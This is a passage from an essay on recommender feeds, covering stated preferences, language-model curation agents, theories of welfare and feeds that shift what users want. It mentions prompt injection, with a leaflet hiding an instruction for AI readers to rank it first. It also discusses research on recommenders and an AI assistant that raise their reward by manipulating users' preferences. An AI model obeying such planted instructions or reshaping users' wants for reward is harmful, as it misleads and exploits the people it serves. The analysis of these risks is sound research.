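Other researchers ask people about their values instead of topics. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people completed a questionnaire about their values, and the system used their answers as weights to reorder posts from their own Twitter feeds. The study tested whether people could tell which of two feeds contained more of a value they held, so it shows that the reordering was noticeable but not whether it was good for them. *Alexandria* (2025) lets people reorder their X feeds by picking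 from a library of values, and its designers report that users preferred the whole library to any single list. Values apply across many topics, but they may be little help in a particular dispute, since people on both sides of the high street question could ask for more community and less greed.

The big platforms have also begun to accept written requests. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a person can publish a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days. In late 2025, YouTube began testing a custom feed that people shape by typing a prompt on the home page. Both tools are easier to use than *Bonsai*, but they give people less power because the company still decides how much weight to give a request relative to predicted engagement. Requests on Threads are also public, which may encourage people to ask for things that make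 a good impression on others.

That points to a general objection that stated wishes can be aspirational. Suppose Ana asks for long articles on street design and then scrolls past all of them. Perhaps the videos tempted her, as the two-selves model suggests. Or perhaps she never wanted the articles much, and asked for them because she likes to think of herself as someone who reads them. Her request and her scrolling fit both explanations, but a later rating could help to separate them. If she regrets the evenings of videos, temptation is the better explanation, and if she is content with them, the feed should probably take her request less seriously. So a feed that relied on only one kind of evidence would make mistakes that another kind could correct.

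A more practical objection is that most people don't use the controls they have. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users adjust their ranking in any way other than following accounts. On one platform, making a control easier to find increased its use up to tenfold. People at the workshop thought language models might help, but doubted that users who ignore a button would write whole sentences.

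Low use of a setting does not prove that people are satisfied without it. An internal Meta document disclosed in a court case compared two ways of offering to hide like counts on posts. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did so. When Meta turned it on by default, 35% left it on. Neither figure measures how many people want like counts hidden, since most of the difference is inertia. Most users of a stated-utility feed would therefore keep the operator's default.

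### Whom the curator works for

In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar, with Luke Thorburn and colleagues, argues that existing recommenders encourage mass surveillance, concentrate power in platforms, wrongly treat behaviour as preference and weaken people's control over their own attention. They would replace these systems with language-model agents that find and select material for each person, guided by what that person tells them in ordinary language. Such an agent would not need a record of everything Ana had clicked. It could also explain its choices, and she could dispute them.

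They present this as a direction for research and are frank about the difficulties. One is the amount of computing it would take. If posts average 50 words, the 1,700 candidates that X gathers come to 85,000 words, about the length of a novel, and the agent would have to read them every time Ana refreshed her feed. In practice, a method that needs less computing would have to narrow the pool first, and it could reintroduce the old biases unnoticed. Another difficulty is that posts can contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The motoring group could hide an instruction in its leaflet for any language model that reads it to place the leaflet first.

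The harder problem is ensuring that the agent serves the user. Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that companies often tie staff assessments to engagement. An engineer whose bonus depends on viewing time has little reason to build a control that would help Ana get to bed earlier.

Operators' and users' interests do overlap, though this can take a long time to show. Cunningham and his co-authors describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the ranking terms that penalise clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. Platforms typically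 decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, which is too short to see either reversal.

An operator that plans for the long term would therefore treat people better than one that wants quick returns, and might adopt a good deal of stated-preference ranking out of self-interest. But it would have no commercial reason to do more than it needs to keep them as customers. One of Kim's participants suggested a paid tier, which would weaken the link between attention and income. But a subscription company also watches for people who stop visiting, because they tend to cancel.

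In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) conclude that users should control their agents. They warn that surveillance and dependence on the companies that dominate search, communication and shopping will get worse if those companies also run people's agents. They say that agents controlled by users will require public access to computing power and capable models that no platform owns, common technical standards, and rules to stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

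Wiggins's feed is a small working example, with one user, who also runs it, and no advertisers. But it learns from past likes, which are imperfect evidence of what a user values even when the user controls the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about a browser add-on that reorders posts for its user's benefit. If the add-on has data only on what the user does, it will favour whatever engages them most, just as the platform would. So even an agent that works only for the user has to ask the user good questions. Few people will write their own agent, so someone has to supply it. If a company gave Ana a free agent and made its money from publishers who wanted to reach her, she would have traded one conflict of interest for another that was harder to see.

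The remaining obstacle is access to a network's posts. *Bonsai* and Wiggins's feed both depend on Bluesky, which lets outside developers read its posts and publish their own feeds. According to Princeton University, *Bonsai* could not run on a network without that openness. On X, an agent in Ana's browser could reorder the posts that X sends her, as *Alexandria* does, but it could not recover the shopkeepers' survey if X had already left it out.

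## Whether getting what one prefers makes a life go better

A feed that followed Ana's wishes perfectly might still do her no good. Suppose footage of a war abroad has kept her awake for several nights, and she tells her feed never to show her news of it again. Whether blocking that news would make her better off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. People have long disagreed about that. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that living well means letting one's desires grow and satisfying them all, and Socrates disagrees.

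### What each theory of welfare would do with the war news

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into the three kinds Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984, a scheme that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes and criticises. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, also called preference-satisfaction theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

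A hedonist would remove the war news if it gave Ana more pain than pleasure, and would treat her request only as evidence of how she would feel. If she slept even worse for not knowing what had happened, a hedonist would ignore the request. Hedonism also seems to allow comforting lies. If the feed told Ana that the war had ended, and she never learned otherwise, she would stop worrying. Robert Nozick raised the same difficulty by imagining a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like for the rest of their lives, without their knowing that none of it is real. He thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things and not just feel as if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* cautions against treating this as a quick refutation. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure overall if they value real achievements for their own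 sake, which would explain why they don't want to plug in.

Preference-satisfaction theory supports a stated-utility feed less than it first appears to. In its simplest form, the theory holds that Ana is better off whenever something she wants happens, even if she feels no satisfaction. But *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. If she then cancels her trip, the snow does her no good. Defenders of the theory therefore usually count only what people want for its own sake. Ana presumably wants to avoid war news so that she can sleep. If she lies awake anyway, the feed has done what she asked without benefiting her. Most instructions to a feed are also means to an end, since few people want a particular ranking for its own sake.

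Simply adding up fulfilled desires also has an odd result, which Parfit illustrated with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, and the supply is free and unlimited. An addict would fulfil a strong desire every day, yet hardly anyone would call the addiction a benefit. Some theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole. On this view, if Ana wants to be someone who knows what is happening in the world, that desire might outweigh her wish for a quiet evening.

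People can also want things only because they are ignorant. In Heathwood's example, a person longs to eat a slice of cherry pie, unaware that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. Informed-preference theories hold that what benefits people is getting what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated the facts. Suppose that Ana's council is looking for households to take in refugees from the war, and that she would gladly offer her spare room if she knew. On this view, the feed should show her the council's appeal.

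The philosopher James Griffin pointed out a difficulty with this approach. Someone who fully appreciated caviar might want it, but a person who has not acquired the taste would not benefit from being served it. Likewise, a fully informed Ana might enjoy a daily analysis of the front line that the actual Ana could not follow. Peter Railton's version avoids this problem by asking what the informed person would want their actual self to want. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's story of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. A fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and would want the actual Lonnie to want those instead. An Ana who knew everything about the war could similarly wish her actual self a quiet week, interrupted only by the council's appeal.

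Heathwood notes that such an adviser might despise their ignorant self and wish them ill. Requiring the adviser to want what is good for the person would make the definition circular. Zhuang's own objection matters more for feeds. Lonnie's case is easy because health is plainly good for him, and the only remaining question is a medical one. But listening to music is good in itself for some people and not for others, and an observer cannot tell what an informed person would choose without already knowing which kind of person they are. A feed could predict that blocking footage would help Ana sleep, but it would have little basis for determining whether understanding the war is good for her in itself.

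Many objective-list theorists would say that it is, because they count knowledge as good for people. They would therefore have a reason to show Ana some war news even if she never missed it. That reason is not decisive. An article about buses would also teach her something, and their lists can include autonomy, which overriding her request would damage. Critics call these theories élitist for claiming that things can benefit people who neither want nor enjoy them. Hybrid theories avoid the charge by holding that knowledge benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it.

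| Theory | What the feed does with war news | What its operator would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Removes it if Ana is happier without it | How she feels with and without it |
| Simple preference satisfaction | Removes it if doing so gets her what she is really after | Why she made the request |
| Informed preference, in Railton's version | Removes most of it but passes on the appeal | What she would advise herself if she knew everything |
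| Objective list | Includes some, weighed against other goods | How much knowledge of the war matters compared with rest and autonomy |
| Hybrid | Offers it in a form she might welcome | Whether she could come to value it |

None of these theories supports following her request simply because she made it.

### Wanting not to know

A person cannot decide to forget a piece of news in the way they can try caviar and decide never to eat it again. The only way to find out whether Ana would rather have known about the appeal is to show it to her. She cannot ask for it herself, because she does not know it exists. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that users are unaware of new events and so cannot find news through their own queries alone. Ana based her request not to see the war on footage she had already watched, but the request also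 blocked an appeal she had never heard of.

Her request may still be reasonable. When James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced in 2007, he chose not to learn whether he carried a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel used this example in a 2016 essay on what they call deliberate ignorance, according to the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance*. *The calculus of ignorance* paraphrases the reasons they list for choosing not to know, which include controlling one's emotions, avoiding regret, preserving suspense and performing better. Ana wants to control her emotions, and perhaps also to concentrate at work.

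I. J. Good's proof about free evidence does not count against her refusal, because the news harms her by keeping her awake. Suppose the distress from each day's war news makes her 2 points worse off, and one day in 100 the news includes something she can act on, such as the appeal, which is worth 50 points to her. Reading all of it would leave her worse off by an average of 1.5 points a day, so blocking everything is better. A filter that passed on only the useful items would be better still, with a gain of about 0.5 points a day. If each useless item also made her 2 points worse off, she would still benefit as long as the filter sent fewer than 24 of them for each useful one.

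Designers must also choose how cautious such a filter should be. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes that the system should recommend nothing, or prefer options with a lower chance of a bad result, when a recommendation might well leave the user worse off. An item with a one-in-ten chance of being useful to Ana has an expected value of 3 points, but nine times out of ten it would only upset her. A feed that maximised her expected welfare would show it, but one that avoided probable harm would not.

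People can also avoid news because they cannot tell how much of it is true. Bernecker (2021), in *An epistemic defense of news abstinence*, argues that people can be justified in temporarily ignoring the news on a subject, or from a source, under two conditions. They must be surrounded by fake news, or have good reason to think they are, and it must be hard or time-consuming for them to get genuine news or to tell it from the fake. Bernecker also argues that, if both beliefs and conduct are judged by how well they lead to truth, people in such surroundings are required to abstain.

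This argument might apply to Ana if her feed were full of old footage passed off as new. But it would justify a block only until she had an easy way to get reliable reports, which a good feed could provide. *Contra as fake news*, a 2024 reply to Bernecker, argues that people in this position should suspend judgment instead of ignoring the news. That would protect Ana from false beliefs, but she would still have to watch the footage.

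### From choice to preference to welfare

Recommender researchers seldom say which theory of welfare they rely on, and Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field has no coherent one. Researchers typically describe a recommender as estimating users' preferences in order to find good items for them. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this description is also a moral justification, because it implies that recommenders should be judged by how well off they leave people, with satisfied preferences as the measure. That justification requires an account of how people's choices relate to their preferences, and how their preferences relate to their welfare. Khosrowi and Beck find that researchers instead refer vaguely to old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

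Heathwood's history of welfare economics helps to explain the confusion. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou held that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, which he measured indirectly through people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself.

A stated-utility feed avoids inferring preferences from clicks, which often conflict with what people say they want, but giving people what they say they want may still not make their lives better. Asking them whether they are satisfied does not fully solve this problem. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, note that someone who has adapted to poor conditions may report being as content as someone in better conditions. They also doubt that people reflect much on their answers when companies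 ask for feedback so often.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had earlier proposed a way to use preferences without equating them with welfare. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, observe that people do not always pursue their own interests, and that false beliefs can make them prefer what is worse for them. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, concludes that satisfying even informed and rational preferences is not what welfare consists of. But in the next chapter of the same book, *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman argues that preferences can still be evidence of welfare, whichever theory of welfare is true. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three conditions that a choice must meet to count as such evidence:

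- **The person has true beliefs about the options.** Ana may think she has to choose between all the footage and no news, when the feed could send her a weekly summary without pictures.
- **The person is a competent judge of what is good for them.** Ana knows what the footage does to her sleep, but she cannot judge reports she has never seen.
- **The choice aims at the person's own welfare.** Ana might block the war because her children share her tablet, or keep watching it out of a sense of duty to the victims.

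Her request is therefore strong evidence that the footage is bad for her, but weaker evidence that she is better off knowing nothing about the war.

Checking these conditions requires some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch objects that platitudes justify other measures equally well, including surveys of life satisfaction and objective indicators such as literacy, and that Hausman's account gives no reason to follow preferences when the measures disagree. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that Hausman and McPherson have not yet shown that preferences are reliable enough.

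Hersch's objection concerns governments, which can collect many kinds of data before choosing a policy. A feed's operator often has no better evidence of what is good for a particular person than what she says she wants. That is a reason to follow Ana's request for now, but it would be a weaker one if, for instance, most people who blocked news about a war later said they regretted it.

### Replacing preferences with something else

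*The community of advantage* (Sugden 2019) proposes a form of economics that does not use preferences. Many behavioural economists assume that people have "true" preferences hidden by errors of judgment, as if a rational agent were inside a faulty psychological shell. Sugden, also a behavioural economist, finds no satisfactory evidence for this inner agent. If he is right, Ana may have no considered preference about the war, in which case a feed could not discover one. She might give one answer after reading a calm briefing and another after meeting a refugee, and neither would reveal a true preference.

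Sugden would instead judge economic arrangements by how much opportunity they give each person, including opportunities to change their mind. Sugden writes about markets, but the same standard could apply to a feed. Under it, Ana could block posts about the war and lift the block whenever she liked. A block she could never undo would fail the standard, even though she asked for "never". But the standard is little help in ranking posts. As long as Ana can search for the appeal, she has the opportunity to read it wherever the feed puts it, although she will probably never look.

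*Taking psychology seriously* (2025) describes Sugden's approach as a step in the right direction but one that draws too little on psychology. In a reply to other critics, Sugden maintains that opportunity comes before welfare and its ingredients, such as health and the feeling of being in control. Sgarro and Ramachandran prefer the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which also looks at what people are able to do and be, but expects people to examine which of these abilities are worth having. They argue that endless scrolling takes time and mental energy that people need for other things. On this approach, a search box would not be enough if Ana's feed left her too tired to use it.

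*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises using preferences as the target for AI systems in general, and several of its objections apply to a feed's score. A score puts everything on one scale, but some values may have no common measure. To weigh a bad night against a chance to shelter a family, the feed has to assume an exchange rate that Ana may not have. Preferences also leave out much of what people mean by their values. Ana might avoid news of the war because she feels too much for its victims, but she would give the feed the same instruction as someone who avoids it because they feel nothing.

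Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. The standard for a feed might resemble a good librarian's. A good librarian would not press war books on a reader who hadn't asked for them, but might mention the council's appeal. Ana's neighbours would have a say in this standard, so it could include some balance that she did not choose.

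### The right to choose badly

A defender of the stated-utility feed can also argue that Ana has a right to decide what she reads, even when her decision does her no good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory of welfare has no direct moral implications, so someone could believe that Ana would be far better off following the war and also that nobody may make her follow it. On some readings, John Stuart Mill held a view close to this.

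Milano, Taddeo and Floridi's *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* makes a related distinction between recommendations that reduce people's utility and those that violate their rights. If the feed overrode Ana's block and showed her an article she turned out to value, it would raise her utility, but she could still complain that the decision was hers. Milano and colleagues then set rights aside, since designers more often build consequences into their systems, arguably because consequences are easier to implement. This may be one reason recommender research depends so heavily on claims about welfare.

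| Objection | Does it weaken the claim that the feed benefits Ana? | Does it weaken her right to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot value news she has not seen | Yes | No, but she must be able to change her mind |
| Satisfying preferences is not what welfare consists of | Yes | No |
| Other measures of welfare are as good as her request | Yes | No |
| Knowledge is good for her even if she does not want it | Yes | No |
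| The software misunderstood her request | Yes | Yes, because she did not choose the result |
| Her ignorance harms other people | No | Possibly, if the harm is serious |

Few people would treat this right as unlimited. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse to show dieting videos the user wants to see, if research indicates that such videos lead to bad outcomes for people with the disorder. The illness may be affecting that user's choice, whereas there is no similar reason to doubt Ana's wish to avoid war footage.

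The right to choose also supports only part of a stated-utility feed. It does not oblige a company to build the feed Ana wants, any more than it obliges a bookshop to stock a particular novel. If a feed does offer to follow her instructions, the right protects decisions she has made, such as excluding the war or the shopkeepers' survey. But she has made no decision about most of the posts the feed must rank. The feed has to estimate how valuable those posts would be to her, and the objections about welfare apply in full to those estimates.

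## Feeds that change what people want, or stop them changing

Any estimate of what a post is worth to Ana assumes that she already has values to discover, but what she reads this month may affect what she wants next month. A feed designed to satisfy her over a long period can therefore raise its score either by finding posts that suit her or by changing what she wants so that she is easier to satisfy.

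### How a feed can gain by changing its user

Suppose a feed fills each of Ana's weeks with either popular science or posts that provoke outrage, and every Sunday she scores how much the week's reading was worth to her. At first, she gives a week of science 10 and a week of outrage 6. After two weeks of outrage, her tastes change permanently, and she then gives outrage 14 and science 4. Ten weeks of science would total 100, while ten weeks of outrage would total 2 × 6 + 8 × 14 = 124.

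A recommender could arrive at the outrage schedule without anyone intending to manipulate her. Some platforms use reinforcement learning, in which software tries out sequences of actions and comes to favour those that earn the highest total reward. Here it would work as follows:

1. The designers define the reward as the sum of a user's weekly ratings.
2. The software tries different schedules on many people with tastes like Ana's.
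3. People who get outrage give low ratings for two weeks and high ratings afterwards.
4. Their totals end up higher than other people's, so training makes the outrage schedule more common.

The software can do this without a concept of a preference. The rise in ratings after the second week is just another pattern in the data, like people reading more on Sundays. Ana's ratings are honest throughout, so a stated-utility feed can have this incentive as easily as an engagement feed.

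Outrage and science are only examples, but some tastes probably lead to more engagement than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that more content may exist to satisfy some tastes, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. They add that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

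The table scores the two schedules by the values Ana has at different times.

| Values used | Ten weeks of science | Ten weeks of outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's values in each week, as she reads | 100 | **124** |
| Ana's values at the start | **100** | 60 |
| Ana's values after the change | 40 | **140** |

The first row is the feed's score. At the start, Ana would think the outrage schedule much worse than the other, but after the change she would be glad of it. The argument for giving each person the most valuable selection treats that person as the authority on what is valuable to them, but it doesn't settle whether to use Ana's judgement from before the change or after it.

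The answer may depend on how deep the change goes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. If outrage has changed only Ana's passing wants, she may still think of herself as someone who cares about science, and wish she read more of it. The values she started with are then still hers in an important sense, and the feed is failing her. If outrage has changed even her deepest values, she may have no preferences left that would make her object.

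### Predicting a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before releasing it. The designers first train a model on records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. The model infers each person's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. The designers can then simulate a new recommender by using the model to predict a choice from the recommender's list, adding that choice to the person's history, and repeating.

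To judge whether a predicted shift is worrying, they compare it with two benchmarks they consider relatively safe: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences the person would have developed if a recommender had picked items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then score a penalised recommender on each chosen item by adding up the item's value under the person's current preferences, their initial preferences and the random-feed preferences.

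Suppose random posts would not have changed Ana's tastes. Science would then score 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, and outrage 124 + 60 + 60 = 244, so the penalised feed would show her science.

The team tested the idea on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. These users behaved more predictably if their tastes changed in certain ways, so a recommender could gain by changing those tastes. The table shows the average value of what the users chose.

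| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences people ended up with, but its selections had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed people in the same direction, though not as far. The penalty largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

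Those figures come from recommenders trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes worked, which no platform has. When the team used its learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored far higher than the unpenalised one. The model ranked the two correctly but greatly underestimated the harm done by the manipulative, unpenalised recommender, giving it a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

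The researchers built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and their experiment shows that the method can work there. Real people's tastes may change in more complicated ways. The random benchmark is also less neutral than it sounds because, like any baseline drawn from published material, it favours whoever publishes most.

### Three remedies and their failures

The penalty works for Ana only because her first tastes were the better ones. Suppose instead that outrage starts out worth 10 a week to her and science 6, and that two weeks of science would raise science to 14 and lower outrage to 4. These are the earlier numbers with the labels swapped, so the penalised feed now keeps her on outrage. The penalty is the same for both changes, even though most people would call the shift to outrage a corruption and the shift to science an education.

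*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how general this difficulty is. It takes a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions and lets the way a person judges outcomes change, partly because of what the system does. In one example, Bob at first rates conspiracy theories at −100, but once he has seen one he rates them at 100. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings, as he gives them at each step, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each either rewards unwelcome influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system can hardly act.

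One remedy is to stop the feed from planning far ahead. After *n* weeks (two or more), outrage has earned 14*n* − 16 and science 10*n*, so they are equal at four weeks and outrage leads from the fifth. A feed that looked only three weeks ahead would choose science. But such a feed would also overlook harms that take time to appear. Clickbait pleases people at once but gradually destroys their trust, so a system that considers only the next step will keep choosing it, while one that plans further ahead may not. A short horizon also doesn't reverse a shift that has already happened. If a friend's posts got Ana hooked on outrage, a feed planning one week ahead would compare 14 with 4 and keep her there.

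Another remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This removes the reward for creating new tastes, but it can lock people into old ones. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy habits of thought the patient came with. Updating the preferences from time to time may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories.

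Satisfying people's initial preferences can even make them lose those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system optimised for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became.

The most cautious remedy requires the feed to leave the person at least as well off as having no feed, by the values of every self the person might become. Suppose that without a feed Ana would divide the ten weeks equally between science and outrage. That split is worth 80 by her first values and 90 by her later ones. Ten weeks of science are worth only 40 to her later self, and ten weeks of outrage are worth only 60 to her first self, so each option would be vetoed by one of them. Any other mixture would also leave one of them worse off than the equal split.

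The feed can improve on this only by finding something both selves like. Both would approve a series exposing scientific fraud, worth 12 a week to each, for a total of 120. Without such a series, the rule leaves Ana where she would have been anyway. The rule also gives a veto to a self who may never exist, since Ana would not come to love outrage if the feed showed her only science.

People can also resist a feed's influence. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to stop their preferences drifting. This works only for people who notice the drift, and gradual change is easy to miss.

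### Wanting only what is on offer

A feed can also change people by what it leaves out. In *Sour Grapes*, first published in 1983, Elster (2016) discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference that adjusts to what is possible an adaptive preference. If the aim is to satisfy wants, keeping the grapes from the fox is no loss to him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he could not have them, so his opinion is a poor reason to keep them from him.

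Suppose Ana's feed rarely includes long articles about street design. After a year, she says she is no longer interested in long articles, and the feed drops the few that remain. She has described her taste accurately, but that is weak evidence that the feed was right to show her so few. If her wants adapted completely to whatever she saw, she would be equally satisfied with any feed, so her satisfaction could not help its designers choose between feeds.

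Elster distinguishes the fox, whose taste changed without his choosing or noticing it, from people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as some Stoics and Buddhists do. Someone who decides to care less about celebrity gossip, and asks the feed for less of it, is shaping her own character.

### Choosing for a changed self

People face similar problems outside feeds. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. The conservation job suits her present values better because it allows slightly more self-direction. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and police work would then suit her new values slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

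Pettigrew's solution is to take a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. If we average the last two rows of Ana's table this way, science comes out ahead only if her first self gets more than about 71% of the weight. Weighting each self by how long she lasts would not protect Ana, because the later self, which the feed created, would get most of the weight. The outrage schedule has two weeks of the first self and eight of the later one, which gives 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 140 = 124, the same total that originally made the feed choose outrage.

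The average also assumes that a 14 from one self means the same as a 14 from the other. Ana may just have become more excitable and started to use higher numbers. Pettigrew considers a "zero-one rule", under which each self's best option counts as 1 and the worst as 0. If science and outrage are the only options, science would then need just over half the weight to come out ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that such comparisons between selves make sense. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people.

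Paul is best known for arguing that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people's core preferences in ways they cannot imagine beforehand. A feed usually works more gradually. The encyclopedia describes love as a similarly gradual change, in which neither the first coffee nor the first dinner transforms anyone, but both people are profoundly different decades later. Ana could likewise come to love outrage by choosing to read one post after another, without ever deciding to become someone who loves it.

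A platform could let Ana make that decision. Pettigrew suggests that people facing a big choice can learn how it has changed others, and platforms have records of millions of readers. After her first week of reading outrage posts, the platform could tell her that people who continue usually want more of them and lose interest in science. She still could not know what her new tastes would feel like, but the change would no longer happen without her knowledge.

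Some policies aim to make people better off by their own judgment. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test may give no single answer when a choice will transform the person making it, because the person might be happy either way. They think welfare might decide between the options, though they see serious difficulties in comparing such different lives. For Ana, that would mean asking which schedule makes her life go better, and her ratings cannot answer that.

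### Telling education from manipulation

Parents, teachers and friends change what people want, and nobody thinks they should all stop. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. To tell them apart, designers have to understand how the change came about. Three questions can help to separate education from manipulation:

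- Would the person still accept the change after learning exactly how it happened?
- Did the change come with facts, reasons or skills that the person can check elsewhere?
- Can the person still understand what they used to value, and go back to it?

The outrage schedule does badly on all three questions. If Ana learned that the feed gave her two poor weeks because people like her are easier to please afterwards, she would probably feel used. She has learned nothing she could check, and science now bores her. The opposite change does well, since someone who comes to enjoy science can explain what she has learned and can still follow a council row. The second question matters less for pure tastes, because a person can come to love jazz without being able to say why.

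The weakness of the first question is that the changed person has to answer it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant does that, and she ends up contentedly eating fast food. If someone told her how this had happened, she might well approve, so a sufficiently thorough manipulation would pass the test.

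Asking people in advance reduces this problem. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness but wishes he valued it a little less, and expects that spending time with his friend Gail would change him. If Giang asked a feed for more comedy for the same reason, it would help him become someone he already wanted to be. But people can't consent in advance to every change, because they often come to value things they had never heard of.

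Supporters of one-sided feeds can reply that balanced feeds shape preferences too. Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, and Carroll and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that any recommender will have some influence. A year of balanced posts about the high street might make Ana care more about shops, or make her sick of the subject. It might also lead her to assume that every question has two equally good sides. So the fact that one-sided feeds change people is not a reason to prefer balanced ones.

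However, a feed can influence someone without being rewarded for it. A fixed quota of opposing posts scores no higher when Ana's tastes change, so training does not favour one change over another. A feed that maximises her ratings over a year does score higher after some changes. This is an advantage of a quota, but a limited one, because the same incentive returns if the feed ranks the posts within the quota by long-term satisfaction. A stated-utility feed can also avoid most of the incentive by serving only what Ana wants now, but it then misses slow harms such as those of clickbait.

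Both kinds of feed may also weaken people's ability to direct their own attention. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, argue that noticing what matters is a moral skill that people develop through practice. A good friend, for example, learns to tell when someone is depressed and would rather not talk about it. They think recommenders could in principle help people attend to important things, but worry that relying on recommenders leaves less opportunity to practise. That worry applies whether the software picks Ana's favourites or makes sure she hears from shopkeepers.

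### People who seal themselves off

A feed can also prevent changes that would have done someone good. In *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In*, Lamerton describes how this might happen by accident. A user who slightly prefers one kind of content sees more and more of it, and eventually forgets what was good about the alternative. Lamerton concedes that the evidence on whether recommenders polarise people is inconclusive.

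The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris worries more about people who do this on purpose. His 2025 essay "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000" imagines a future in which neither AI nor a small group of people has seized power, everyone has enough to live on, and no government dictates how far AI may help people protect their beliefs from outside influence. Even then, he expects two developments to reinforce each other.

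AI makes the outside world more dangerous to people's values, because it can produce media and personal approaches designed to change each individual's mind. Parents who fear the outside world will often be right. AI also makes isolation easier. Today, parents who want to keep their children away from mainstream culture have to vet books and friends, and often accept worse schooling and job prospects. AI could write thousands of gripping novels that share the family's beliefs, teach excellent mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needs a job, the children lose no income by growing up apart. If people also stop dying of old age, the elders who made the rules may never hand over to a new generation.

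In the essay's main example, a pastor asks an AI how contact with AI will affect his congregation. It replies that members will lose their faith unless they deliberately use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. Some members follow the advice and remain believers for a very long time.

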